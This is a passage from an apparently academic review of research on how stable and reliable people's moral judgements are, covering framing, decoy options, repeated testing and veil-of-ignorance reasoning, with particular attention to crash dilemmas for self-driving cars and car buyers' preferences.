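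The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies reported suspiciously large effects, and many results were barely statistically significant, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown and got a corrected effect of d = 0.22. On the same assumptions, that would move approval from about 46% to 54%. This could still change which side has the majority, but only if opinion was already nearly even.

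Crash dilemmas may also be less sensitive to wording than the experiments in this pool. Of the 243 measured effects, 207 (85%) came from the disease problem and its variants, in which the choice is nearly always between a certain outcome and a gamble. Wording could affect how people feel about taking a gamble without affecting how they compare two certain deaths. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, an experiment with 1,040 participants, found no significant difference between frames for the trolley problem.

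### Changing the task

Slovic and Lichtenstein tested procedure invariance with casino bets, and Landy, Lemli and colleagues later tested it with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save others. Their paper, *Moral preference reversals* (2024), reports three reversals across six studies with 719 participants. An earlier poster on the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives detailed figures for slightly different samples.

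The researchers wrote pairs of scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, a person kills someone directly and violently to save 100 others. In the other, a person kills someone indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save five. When separate groups rated the two types of killing, the direct killings were rated worse, averaging 0.13 against 1.32 on a scale where higher numbers meant more right. Participants who saw both scenarios on one page rated the direct killings slightly better, at 0.59 against 0.50.

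People who see only one scenario may find it hard to judge how much it matters that 100 lives are at stake rather than five, but the difference is obvious once they see both numbers. The ranking did change, but participants who compared the scenarios had hardly any preference between them (0.59 versus 0.50).

The other two reversals involved a matching task, in which one number was missing and participants filled it in so that the two acts became equally right. Someone might answer that killing one person directly to save 20 would be exactly as right as killing one indirectly to save five. It follows that killing directly to save 100 would be better. Landy and colleagues compared the preferences that these answers implied with the preferences that people expressed by choosing or rating:

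| Participants | Favoured direct killing to save 100 when choosing or rating | Favoured it when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, choice against matching | 60% | 92% |
| Different people, rating against matching | 53% | 93% |
| The same 134 students, about two weeks apart | 53% | 86% |

The last row is the most useful because each student did both kinds of task. The 33-point gap means that at least a third of the students' verdicts, on average, depended on the method. Students who said they trusted their intuitions were more likely to reverse, though the correlation was weak (0.24).

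Matching made people look much less concerned about saving lives in Slovic's road-safety study, but more concerned in Landy's dilemmas. The two results may have the same cause. When people choose between options, they may pick the one that is better on the most important attribute, as in Slovic's baseball experiment, while matching gives the other attribute more weight. People presumably cared more about lives than money in the road-safety study, and in Landy's dilemmas they may have cared more about the violence of the killing than the number saved.

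The conclusion that the tasks are equivalent is open to challenge. Someone who believes that no number of lives could justify a violent killing can't fill in a number that reflects that belief. If they fill one in anyway, they appear to accept a trade-off that they reject, so some of the reversals may occur because the task doesn't suit their values. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot, much as Slovic thought they construct preferences between products.

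A smaller gap appears when researchers ask people what they would do instead of what is acceptable. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, participants favoured saving the greater number 43% of the time when they judged whether the act was acceptable and 51% when they chose whether to do it. A survey's result can therefore depend on which question its designers ask, though the gap does not violate procedure invariance because the questions are different.

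### Adding an option that few people want

A survey can also shift answers by including an extra option. When Bigman and Gray added the equality option, many respondents chose it, which is unsurprising if they liked it. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, instead added decoys, options that are plainly worse than one of the others and that few people choose. In one of their cases, a hurricane has hit a small town and the participant picks a rescue plan:

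| Plan | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25 |
| B | 30% | 33 |
| Decoy that resembles A | 40% | 22 |
| Decoy that resembles B | 25% | 33 |

Participants saw A, B and one of the decoys, and later saw A and B with the other decoy. A and B save nearly the same number of people on average (10 and 9.9), so it is reasonable to prefer either. But the decoy should not affect which of them someone prefers. One decoy, a 40% chance of saving 22 people, is worse than A, and that is no reason to prefer A to B.

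Nonetheless, the decoys had some influence. People tended to choose A when the decoy resembled A, and B when the decoy resembled B. In one experiment, 475 Americans answered the two versions a day apart. When the decoys were worse in one respect, participants switched in the direction of the decoy in 22% of cases and against it in 15%. When the decoys were worse in both respects, they switched in each direction in 23% of cases, which suggests no overall influence. In a further experiment, 456 people answered both versions in one session. They gave consistent answers about 80% of the time, possibly because they remembered their earlier choices. When they did switch, they followed the decoy about twice as often as they went against it.

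One scenario involved an unavoidable car accident, with options that differed in the kind of injury and its probability. Among participants who switched between the two main options, 79% switched in the direction the decoy favored in the earlier experiment, and 62% did in the later one. The size of the effect varied a lot between scenarios. Two scenarios about buying products from companies that treat their workers well or badly showed no decoy effect at first, but showed a strong one after Hao and Lewis widened the price differences.

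Hao and Lewis don't take the reversals as a sign of irrationality. People have only a rough sense of how good each option is, so when A and B are hard to compare, noticing that A clearly beats a third option may be a sensible clue. In a parallel experiment with money, participants who reversed more often chose bets with higher expected winnings. Relying on this clue may explain why a decoy would influence someone with steady values. But their answer is no better as evidence of a priority between A and B, since they would have picked the other plan if the researcher had included a different decoy.

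### Drawings and animations

Researchers have also varied how they show traffic scenes. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 103 people schematic black-and-white drawings and, about a year later, showed 101 others 3D animations of the same scenes. Participants, most of them university students, rated from 1 to 5 how relevant ten considerations were to what the car should do, including physical harm, a pedestrian's responsibility for the danger, and damage to the car. Each type of scene had a critical version, in which the car's brakes had failed, and a non-critical version with little or no risk of injury.

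The largest change came in non-critical scenes. Averaged over the relevant scenes, damage to the car ranked first of the ten considerations for people who saw drawings and sixth for those who saw animations. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference a little, because the considerations ranked third to sixth were almost level in the animation group. But in the scene designed to test damage to the car, people who saw the drawing rated such damage well above physical harm (3.81 to 2.66), while people who saw the animation rated physical harm higher (3.38 to 3.11).

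Gros and colleagues interpret the results as showing that animations encourage people to focus on minimising harm. But they note that the formats differed in colour, depth, movement and background detail, so the study cannot identify which feature mattered. People may also have thought they were judging different situations. Of those who saw drawings of the non-critical scenes, 60% recognised them as non-critical, against 50% of those who saw animations. People who thought a pedestrian was in danger would have had good reason to give less weight to damage to the car's paintwork.

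In the critical scenes, which are much closer to crash dilemmas, the two formats produced almost the same ranking. Physical harm came first in both, followed by psychological harm and vulnerability, and only the two lowest considerations, arrival time and social status, swapped places. Some scores shifted, such as the pedestrian's moral responsibility, which rose from 3.12 to 3.55 with animation. But these results are little reason to think the Moral Machine would have found different priorities with films, at least among students like these. Virtual reality, which puts people inside the scene, may work differently.

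### From framing to unreliability

The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects in 2008 to argue against trusting moral intuitions, by which he meant moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know it, those intuitions are not justified unless inference from other beliefs confirms them.
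2. An intuition is unreliable wherever framing effects influence it.
3. Framing effects influence people's moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without such confirmation.

Some respondents may still have considered judgements. A woman who wants the car to swerve could defend her answer with a principle about saving more lives, and give arguments for that principle. But a survey that records only her answer doesn't show whether she could do this.

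Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument and challenges the next two. She argues that a way of forming beliefs can be reliable without being perfect, as eyesight can be even though it sometimes misleads us. She judges reliability by the chance that a person would have given an incompatible verdict if the frame alone had been different, and she estimates that chance from the gap between groups who saw different frames. If 90% of people approve of an act under one description and 20% under another, she puts the chance at 70%.

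In the studies she reviewed, the gap between wordings averaged about 20 percentage points, so she estimated that around 80% of judgements would have stayed the same under either wording. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if the chance that it is wrong is as high as 45%, and 20% is well below that. The chance of error from wording is lower still if one of the two verdicts is correct, because a person whose verdict follows the wording is then right under one of them. If people meet both wordings equally often, a 20% chance of flipping implies only a 10% chance of error from wording, though there may be other sources of error.

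She also considers what happens if several frames affect a judgement at once. If there were three, each with an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

Nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way, and people who resist one may well resist the others, which would lower the figure.

Demaree-Cotton adds that the experiments probably exaggerate how unstable moral opinions are in general, because framing effects are weaker when people hold strong views or the matter involves them personally. This seems right, but it gives little reason to think that answers to crash surveys are stable. Whether a car should kill its passenger or three pedestrians is the sort of strange, difficult question on which she expects people's attitudes to be weak.

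### How many people change their answers

McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups does not reveal how many individuals would change their verdict. A small example shows why. Suppose that four groups of 100 people each consider whether the car with failed brakes should swerve, and imagine that we know what everyone would answer under both a "save" wording and a "kill" wording:

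| Group | Swerve under both | Stay under both | Swerve only with "save" | Swerve only with "kill" | Total for swerving ("save" / "kill") | People who change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 / 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 / 60 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 / 40 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 60 / 40 | 80 |

A researcher who gave each wording to different people would find no framing effect in groups A and B, although most people in group B change their answers. Groups C and D would show the same 20-point effect, but four times as many people change their answers in D as in C. If s is the share who would swerve only with "save" and k is the share who would swerve only with "kill", the gap between the two wordings' totals is s − k, while the share who change their answers is s + k. Demaree-Cotton's method treats these as equal by assuming that k is zero,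 so her 20% is a minimum for the share who change.

The assumption looks doubtful, at least for decoys. In Hao and Lewis's experiment, which compared answers given a day apart, 22% of pairs of answers shifted in the direction the simpler kind of decoy favored, and 15% shifted the opposite way. Comparing group totals would show a net shift of 7 points, even though participants switched between the two main options in 37% of pairs.

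Average ratings can also mislead, because they don't show how many people changed their answers or by how much. Rehren and Blunden report that the order of trolley cases moved the average verdict in an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman by half a point on a seven-point scale. Half of the participants might each have moved by one point, possibly without anyone changing their view of whether the act was good or bad. Or one participant in twelve might have moved from one end of the scale to the other.

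To find out how many people change their answers, researchers have to give the same people both versions of a question. Only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald's analysis contributed results of this kind. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparisons between groups cannot settle how reliable moral judgements are. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, though not all.

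When a study shows the same people two wordings of a question, those who recognise the case may repeat their earlier answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which hides some of the wording's effect. People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In the repetition study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, an average of 14% reversed their verdict within about a week. If 25% of people changed their answers between two wordings a week apart, the wording might therefore account for only about 11 percentage points. A good experiment needs a comparison group that reads the same wording both times.

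It would also help to know whose answers change. Demaree-Cotton points out that a 20% rate could mean everyone is swayed a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never. She suspects the truth is in between. Whoever writes a mandatory ethics setting could commission surveys with several wordings and look for majorities that hold across all of them. Someone buying a car with a personal ethics setting would probably read one description of each option, and might choose differently if the brochure listed the people each setting would kill instead of those it would save.

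## Whether people repeat their answers, and what they do on reconsidering

Researchers can also ask people the same question, in the same words, on another day. If someone has a considered value that settles the case, their second answer should match the first unless they have gained a reason to change it.

### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". They rated the same acts again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

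The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, who described it as highly consistent. Psychologists often accept 0.70 as adequate for a questionnaire. But a correlation mainly reflects whether the people who gave higher ratings than others the first time did so again, and it doesn't show how many changed sides, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted the changes. About half of the ratings (49%) moved by at least a point. On average, 14% were reversals, which crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off "Neither". The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most of these people moved further than from 3 to 5.

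Over the six dilemmas, 54% of participants reversed at least once. It would be natural to see the other 46% as people with settled views, but some people would avoid reversing by luck. Reversal rates ran from 8% for the transplant dilemma to 20% for one called "Gas". If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, and each reversal had been independent of the others, the results would have looked much the same:

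| Number of reversals | Share of participants | Share expected if all were equally prone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

Slightly more people than expected never reversed their answers, so some may be steadier than others, but there is little sign that half the people are steady and the other half changeable. Demaree-Cotton asks whether everyone is swayed sometimes or a few people always are. The first possibility is closer to the truth, at least when people answer the same question again.

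Trolley-type dilemmas may be unusually hard because they deliberately set one moral concern against another. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found similar correlations in earlier research on other moral questions, including general statements about fairness and loyalty. They also considered whether people had become more confident by the second session. If so, ratings should have moved towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on the same side of the midpoint did.

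### Did people have reasons to change?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third session after another six to eight days to find out whether reasons explained the reversals. Of those invited, 241 gave usable answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first checked whether the changes had lasted. Someone who had reversed between the first two sessions had nearly five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third, and so returning to the original side. They conclude that changes did not generally persist, but that may be too strong. Overall, 12% of judgements reversed between the second and third sessions. Combined with the fivefold odds, this implies very roughly that a third of the people who had changed sides went back, while about 9% of the others changed sides. Most reversals may therefore have lasted another week. This is weak evidence that people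 had a reason for changing, however, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would also stay on the new side half the time.

The researchers also gave participants three short tests of thinking style, which measured openness to contrary evidence, enjoyment of mental effort, and the habit of checking a tempting first answer. If people had changed their judgements by reasoning, the more reflective ones should have changed more. None of the tests strongly predicted reversals, although the test of enjoyment of mental effort was too unreliable to provide much evidence.

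Participants' own reports are more informative. Nearly half (46.5%) had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between sessions, but only 16.2% said this had changed their mind about any of them. This smaller group made 18.8% of the reversals between the first two sessions, so they reversed their answers only slightly more often than everyone else. People are often wrong about why they change their minds, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, and some may have forgotten a passing thought that made a difference. Even so, about four-fifths of the reversals came from people who did not recall any reflection that had changed their view.

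People can still respond to reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which participants abandoned a moral belief after hearing a strong counter-argument or noticing that it conflicted with a principle they held. Without such a push, people seem to change many answers over an ordinary week but have few reasons for the changes.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people repeat their choices in a format like the Moral Machine's, with no scale and no "Neither" option. Participants read descriptions of two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs recurred, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first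 study and 52 in a second.

Some of the recurring pairs were easy, but in the hard ones, different considerations favored different patients. In one hard pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had waited only three years, had no dependants and was obese. Participants as a group chose A 53% of the time.

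Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a pair as the share of times the person gave their more common answer. Someone who chose A eight times out of ten would be 80% stable, and the minimum is 50%. Average stability was 99% or higher for the easy pairs and about 86 to 88% for the three hard pairs in the second study. They report instability of around 10 to 18% in controversial cases. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

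Stability of 86% means instability of 14%, which looks like an exact match for the 14% of judgements that reversed in the trolley study. The two figures measure different things, however. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared one answer with another, while Boerstler and colleagues compared each answer with the person's usual one. Suppose a woman chooses A on 86% of occasions and B on 14%. If we pick two occasions at random, her answers differ when she chose A and then B, or B and then A. The probability is

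2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%.

The average for the whole group is a little lower because some people are more stable than others. If half the participants were 100% stable and half were 72% stable, average stability would still be 86%. The stable half would never contradict themselves and the less stable half would do so in 40% of pairs of occasions, so the average would be 20%. Using the actual spread of stability scores for the hard pair above gives about 19%.

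The trolley figure also needs adjusting, because participants in that study could answer "Neither". If Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had made them choose, and the undecided had chosen at random, about half of the 11% who moved onto or off the midpoint would have counted as reversals, raising the total from 14% to nearly 20%. With that adjustment, people in both studies contradicted themselves about one time in five. The match may be partly coincidence, since the kidney figure covers only the hard pairs and includes some repetitions within a single session.

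### Why hard cases are unstable

Carelessness does not seem to explain much of the instability in the kidney studies. Participants took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. For the hard pair described above, unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and usual ones 9.1 seconds. Looking only at slower answers did not make people appear more consistent.

Close calls explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, then added up the weights to give each patient a priority score. On the hard pairs, participants' answers were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close together (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores). The earlier model of close calls predicts this pattern for someone with fixed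 values. Boerstler and colleagues also allow that some participants were indifferent between the two patients, and point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

But the weights may not have stayed fixed. Boerstler and colleagues trained a statistical model on each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choices between all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73%. This small gap understates how much more people resembled themselves than strangers, because the researchers trained each same-person model on a single session and each model for comparing people on all of a person's sessions, and models trained on less data are noisier. When they applied the single-session method to an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly,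 agreement was only 89%. Measured against that fairer benchmark, real people fell about nine points short of perfect consistency.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was again higher when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants, particularly the steadier ones, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept shifting the weight they gave to different features.

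The first pattern has two possible explanations. A man who begins by considering eight features and ends up considering two may have worked out what matters to him, or he may be tired of reading. His later answers are more trustworthy if he has worked it out, but his earlier ones are better if he is tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to collect people's reasons as well. Their question about which answers an AI system should follow also applies to a personal ethics setting that an owner has changed twice.

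### The missing study of crashes

Neither the trolley study nor the kidney studies involved vehicles, and Boerstler and colleagues say the results might be very different for autonomous vehicles. No published study appears to have given the same people the same crash dilemma on separate days. Hao and Lewis repeated a car-accident scenario a day later, but with a different decoy. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) examined why experts on autonomous vehicles change or keep their opinions in trolley problems in *All things equal*, but the study is qualitative, so it can't show how often they change them.

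*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) is the closest experiment to a repetition test. It asked 239 Italians to judge crashes involving a self-driving car at three stages of a single study, and at each stage they knew more about who they were in the scene. A participant who learns that she is the passenger has new information, so the study does not test whether people repeat their answers to the same question.

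Until someone runs such a test, the best guess comes from the kidney results. They suggest that people would give nearly the same answer each time to a dilemma in which every consideration favours the same side. People would probably contradict themselves much more often when a dilemma sets one child against two women, or a passenger against a pedestrian crossing illegally. These harder dilemmas matter more to anyone writing a rule, because the easy ones can mostly be settled without a survey.

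### What people do with a second chance

*Fallible but improvable* examines whether people's answers improve, whereas a repetition study shows only how often they change. In its main experiment, 1,313 people each used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs.

The 62% figure makes people look more inconsistent than they were, because a difference of a single point counted as an inconsistency. The average difference across all the pairs was about one point out of a possible five. In the trolley study, half the ratings changed by at least a point even though the dilemma was identical, so some of the 62% probably comes from people using a rating scale loosely.

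All the participants then judged the cases a second time, under one of three conditions. The researchers added up the differences in each person's five pairs to get an inconsistency score:

| Second round | Average fall in inconsistency score | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens again | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 38% | 52% |
| Both on one screen, after a prompt | 48% | 51% |

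Showing the cases side by side made a clear difference. The prompt showed people their own first answers and asked whether these were consistent. Its extra effect could be due to chance (p = 0.069), and it did not increase the share of pairs that people made fully consistent.

People's judgements did become more consistent. The last column alone would overstate the improvement, because some inconsistent answers would have come to match by chance the second time. But chance should also create new inconsistencies, and the overall score would include these because it covers all five pairs. That score fell even when the cases stayed on separate screens.

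A desire to look consistent does not easily explain these people's answers. Participants who see two cases side by side can probably guess what the researcher is checking, and they could give both the same number to satisfy the researcher. But the prompt, which asked people outright whether they had contradicted themselves, should have embarrassed them more than anything else in the experiment, and it produced no more full agreement than the side-by-side display. People trying to impress the researcher would also be unlikely to admit that their answers were inconsistent and then leave them unchanged, as many participants did, or to remove inconsistencies they had never acknowledged, as others did.

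A simpler explanation is that people care about treating like cases alike but do not notice when they fail to. The same may be true of visitors to the Moral Machine who dropped their preference for higher-status people when using the sliders. Noticing that two cases are alike is part of reflection and the first step towards reflective equilibrium.

It is only the first step, though. Suppose a man approves of a car swerving into one person to spare three, then disapproves when he reads an equivalent version. He can become consistent by approving of both or by disapproving of both, and either would earn the same consistency score. To choose between them, he needs a principle or a view about which of his first reactions deserves more trust. He might also decide that the researchers are wrong and the cases differ in a way that matters, so that reflection leads him to keep both answers. This may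 explain some of the 30% of inconsistent pairs that stayed exactly the same.

The experiment was also short, and people may drift back to their first judgements within days, as they did in the experiments by Simon and colleagues. A stronger test would bring participants back a month later, give them a new pair of cases with the same structure, and ask for the principle behind their answers. People who had made their earlier answers consistent only for the researcher's sake would have little principle to apply to the new pair.

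### Judging without knowing whom one would be

Rawls proposed a different aid to reflection, the veil of ignorance. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, so nobody could favour themselves. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the idea to individual dilemmas. Participants first considered a case as if they might be any of the people affected, then answered the ordinary version of the question.

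In the version about self-driving cars, a crash threatened one passenger and nine pedestrians. Some participants first imagined having one chance in ten of being the passenger and nine in ten of being one of the pedestrians. They were more likely than people who had not done this exercise to say that cars should be required to save the greater number. The exercise had the same effect in other cases. *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes one in which more people were willing to take a patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. In another, with $200 at stake, more people chose a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India over one that would cure one person in the United States.

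Because the exercise came first, participants might have repeated its answer afterwards just to avoid contradicting themselves. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the pull of an earlier answer on a later one, cannot explain their results, nor can reasoning about probabilities or merely taking another person's perspective. Bruno and colleagues also found that the veil affected judgements about self-driving cars, but its influence seemed to depend on the order in which people received information. This is a problem for the view that the veil reveals what people would think on reflection, because reflection should remove the influence of order.

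Another criticism, from Martin, Kusev and colleagues, whose work Bruno and colleagues describe, is that a participant who is nine times as likely to be a pedestrian as the passenger has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. Such a participant has a 90% chance of surviving if cars save the nine pedestrians, but a 10% chance if cars save the passenger. Martin and colleagues therefore gave people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that self-interest favoured neither policy. These participants still wanted the car to save the greater number more often than did participants who had to imagine being the passenger.

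This second result is useful because it suggests that selfish calculation is not the whole explanation, but the criticism is less convincing as an objection to the original odds. If there are one passenger and nine pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of them, you have a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian. Even odds give the passenger as much weight as all the pedestrians together, which is an odd way to be impartial. The veil is also supposed to work through self-interest, making people impartial because they cannot tell which choice would favour them in particular.

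More seriously, the exercise nearly assumes its conclusion. It favours saving the greater number partly because it uses the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil. Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose whatever gives the highest average benefit, which in a crash means saving the most lives. Rawls did not allow people behind the veil to use such odds. He thought they should protect whoever ends up worst off, a rule known as maximin. When somebody dies whatever the car does, the worst position is death under either policy, so maximin does not favour either one.

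Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. The experiments don't justify that conclusion, and the veil of ignorance does not always lead people to consequentialist choices. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, researchers at Google DeepMind had people choose principles for AI behind the veil, and they said in Nautilus that they wanted people's considered views. In their five studies, with 2,508 participants, the veil led people to prioritize the least advantaged, as Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*. The veil can remove one source of bias, but the principle people then choose depends on the problem.

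Veil-of-ignorance reasoning has its most striking effect on preferences about age, where earlier surveys disagreed most. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the Covid-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients. Older participants normally opposed this, but they favoured it when they considered which policy they would want if they did not know whether they were younger or older. The result held in two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people.

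The researchers conclude that the veil eliminated a self-serving bias, and for many participants that is probably right. An older woman who opposes the policy only because she would lose by it does not hold a considered value. But another woman of the same age might oppose it because she thinks every patient has an equal claim to treatment, however many years they have left. Behind the veil, the researchers ask her which policy she would want for herself. She might be young, so she has a good reason to want the young saved, even if she still believes that every patient has an equal claim. To learn whether she had overcome a bias or merely answered a different question, the researchers would have to show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

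## What people choose for everyone's car and for their own

A person behind a veil of ignorance does not know who they would be in the crash, but a car buyer knows she will usually be the one inside the car. If she wants other cars to save the most lives but wants her own to protect her, her answer depends on what she stands to lose, and she needs a principle that justifies the difference.

### Approving of one car and buying another

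*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also marked the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and their median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

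In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even those who imagined a relative rated sacrificing both passengers as slightly more moral than the scale's midpoint. But when people rated their likelihood of buying such a car from 1 to 100, the median was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several crash algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, also found that the preferences of 460 people in China differed significantly between designing cars and choosing one to buy.

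Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. The car with failed brakes, one passenger and three pedestrians ahead shows how this works. Suppose that everyone owns a car and everyone walks equally often. Let r be the small yearly chance that a person's own car faces this choice while she is in it. Each such crash endangers three pedestrians, so her chance of standing in front of somebody else's car is 3r. Her yearly risk of dying in these crashes is then:

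| | Other cars save the most lives | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car saves the most lives | r | 4r |
| Her car protects its occupants | 0 | 3r |

A buyer who chooses a car that protects her lowers her risk by r, whatever other people buy. But if everyone does this, each person's risk is 3r instead of r.

Respondents did not welcome a law enforcing the sacrifice in every car, even though it would solve the social dilemma. In the fifth survey (376 people), the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70 out of 100, but average support for enforcing it by law was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

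Some respondents may distrust government. Others may think that giving up one's life for strangers is admirable but not required, as many people think about donating a kidney to a stranger. Someone with this view could call the self-sacrificing car more moral, buy the protective one and oppose the law without contradiction. A scale that measures how moral an act is does not separate what people admire from what they think everyone must do. The 76% may therefore overstate how many people believe, on reflection, that cars ought to sacrifice their passengers.

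Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the surveys presented buyers with only the passenger's perspective, although car buyers are also pedestrians. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this objection in two experiments with 300 people each. Participants split £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and a car that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. People who imagined being the passenger put less money on the swerving car than on the other, by £10,040 in the first experiment and £5,973 in the second. People who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians put more on the swerving car, by £30,027 in the first experiment and £28,360 in the second.

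The effect is large, but it does not show that the dilemma was an illusion. A buyer who walks to work has a selfish reason to care about other people's cars, but her own purchase does not change those. In the table, being a pedestrian therefore gives her a selfish reason to want the left-hand column but none to choose the top row. The participants may have taken an impartial view and bought accordingly, which would count in favour of their judgement. Or they may have forgotten that they were choosing one car and not a policy, which is easy because the scenario never mentions who owns the car. They also had to spend the whole budget, so the amounts do not show whether anyone wanted either car.

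### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Surveys sometimes change both the respondent's stake and the question at once. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) includes a questionnaire with two versions of a crash in which a car must either hit a man who has fallen in front of a mountain tunnel or kill its passenger. In one version, respondents imagine they are in the car and say what "your autonomous car" should do. In the other, they vote in a referendum on a law for all such cars. If the answers differ, the reason could be the change in stake or the move from one crash to a law. Experiments that assign people a role and keep the question the same avoid this problem.

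Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, first asked people to choose whether a self-driving car would kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Among those who imagined being the pedestrian, 22.8% chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 30.7% of observers and 32.4% of those who imagined being the passenger, so about two-thirds of that last group chose their own death. The time limit made a bigger difference than the role, with 21.5% choosing to kill the pedestrian when they had five seconds to answer and 36.5% when they had thirty.

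The team's last experiment is more informative because the same people took all three roles. In a Danish laboratory, 128 participants judged 28 dilemmas as observers, then judged them again as passengers and as pedestrians. These are the shares of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians:

| Time limit | As pedestrian | As observer | As passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 32.1% | 38.8% | 54.9% |
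| 60 seconds | 43.1% | 49.6% | 57.9% |

When participants had more time, the gap between answers given as a passenger and as a pedestrian shrank from 23 percentage points to 15. In the team's earlier online surveys, the gap was not statistically significant among people who had longer to answer. A little thought may therefore remove some of the effect of self-interest. The effect did not disappear in the laboratory, where at least 15% of the less hurried judgements changed with the participant's role. Random changes of mind cannot easily explain this, because they would move answers in both directions and leave the totals about equal.

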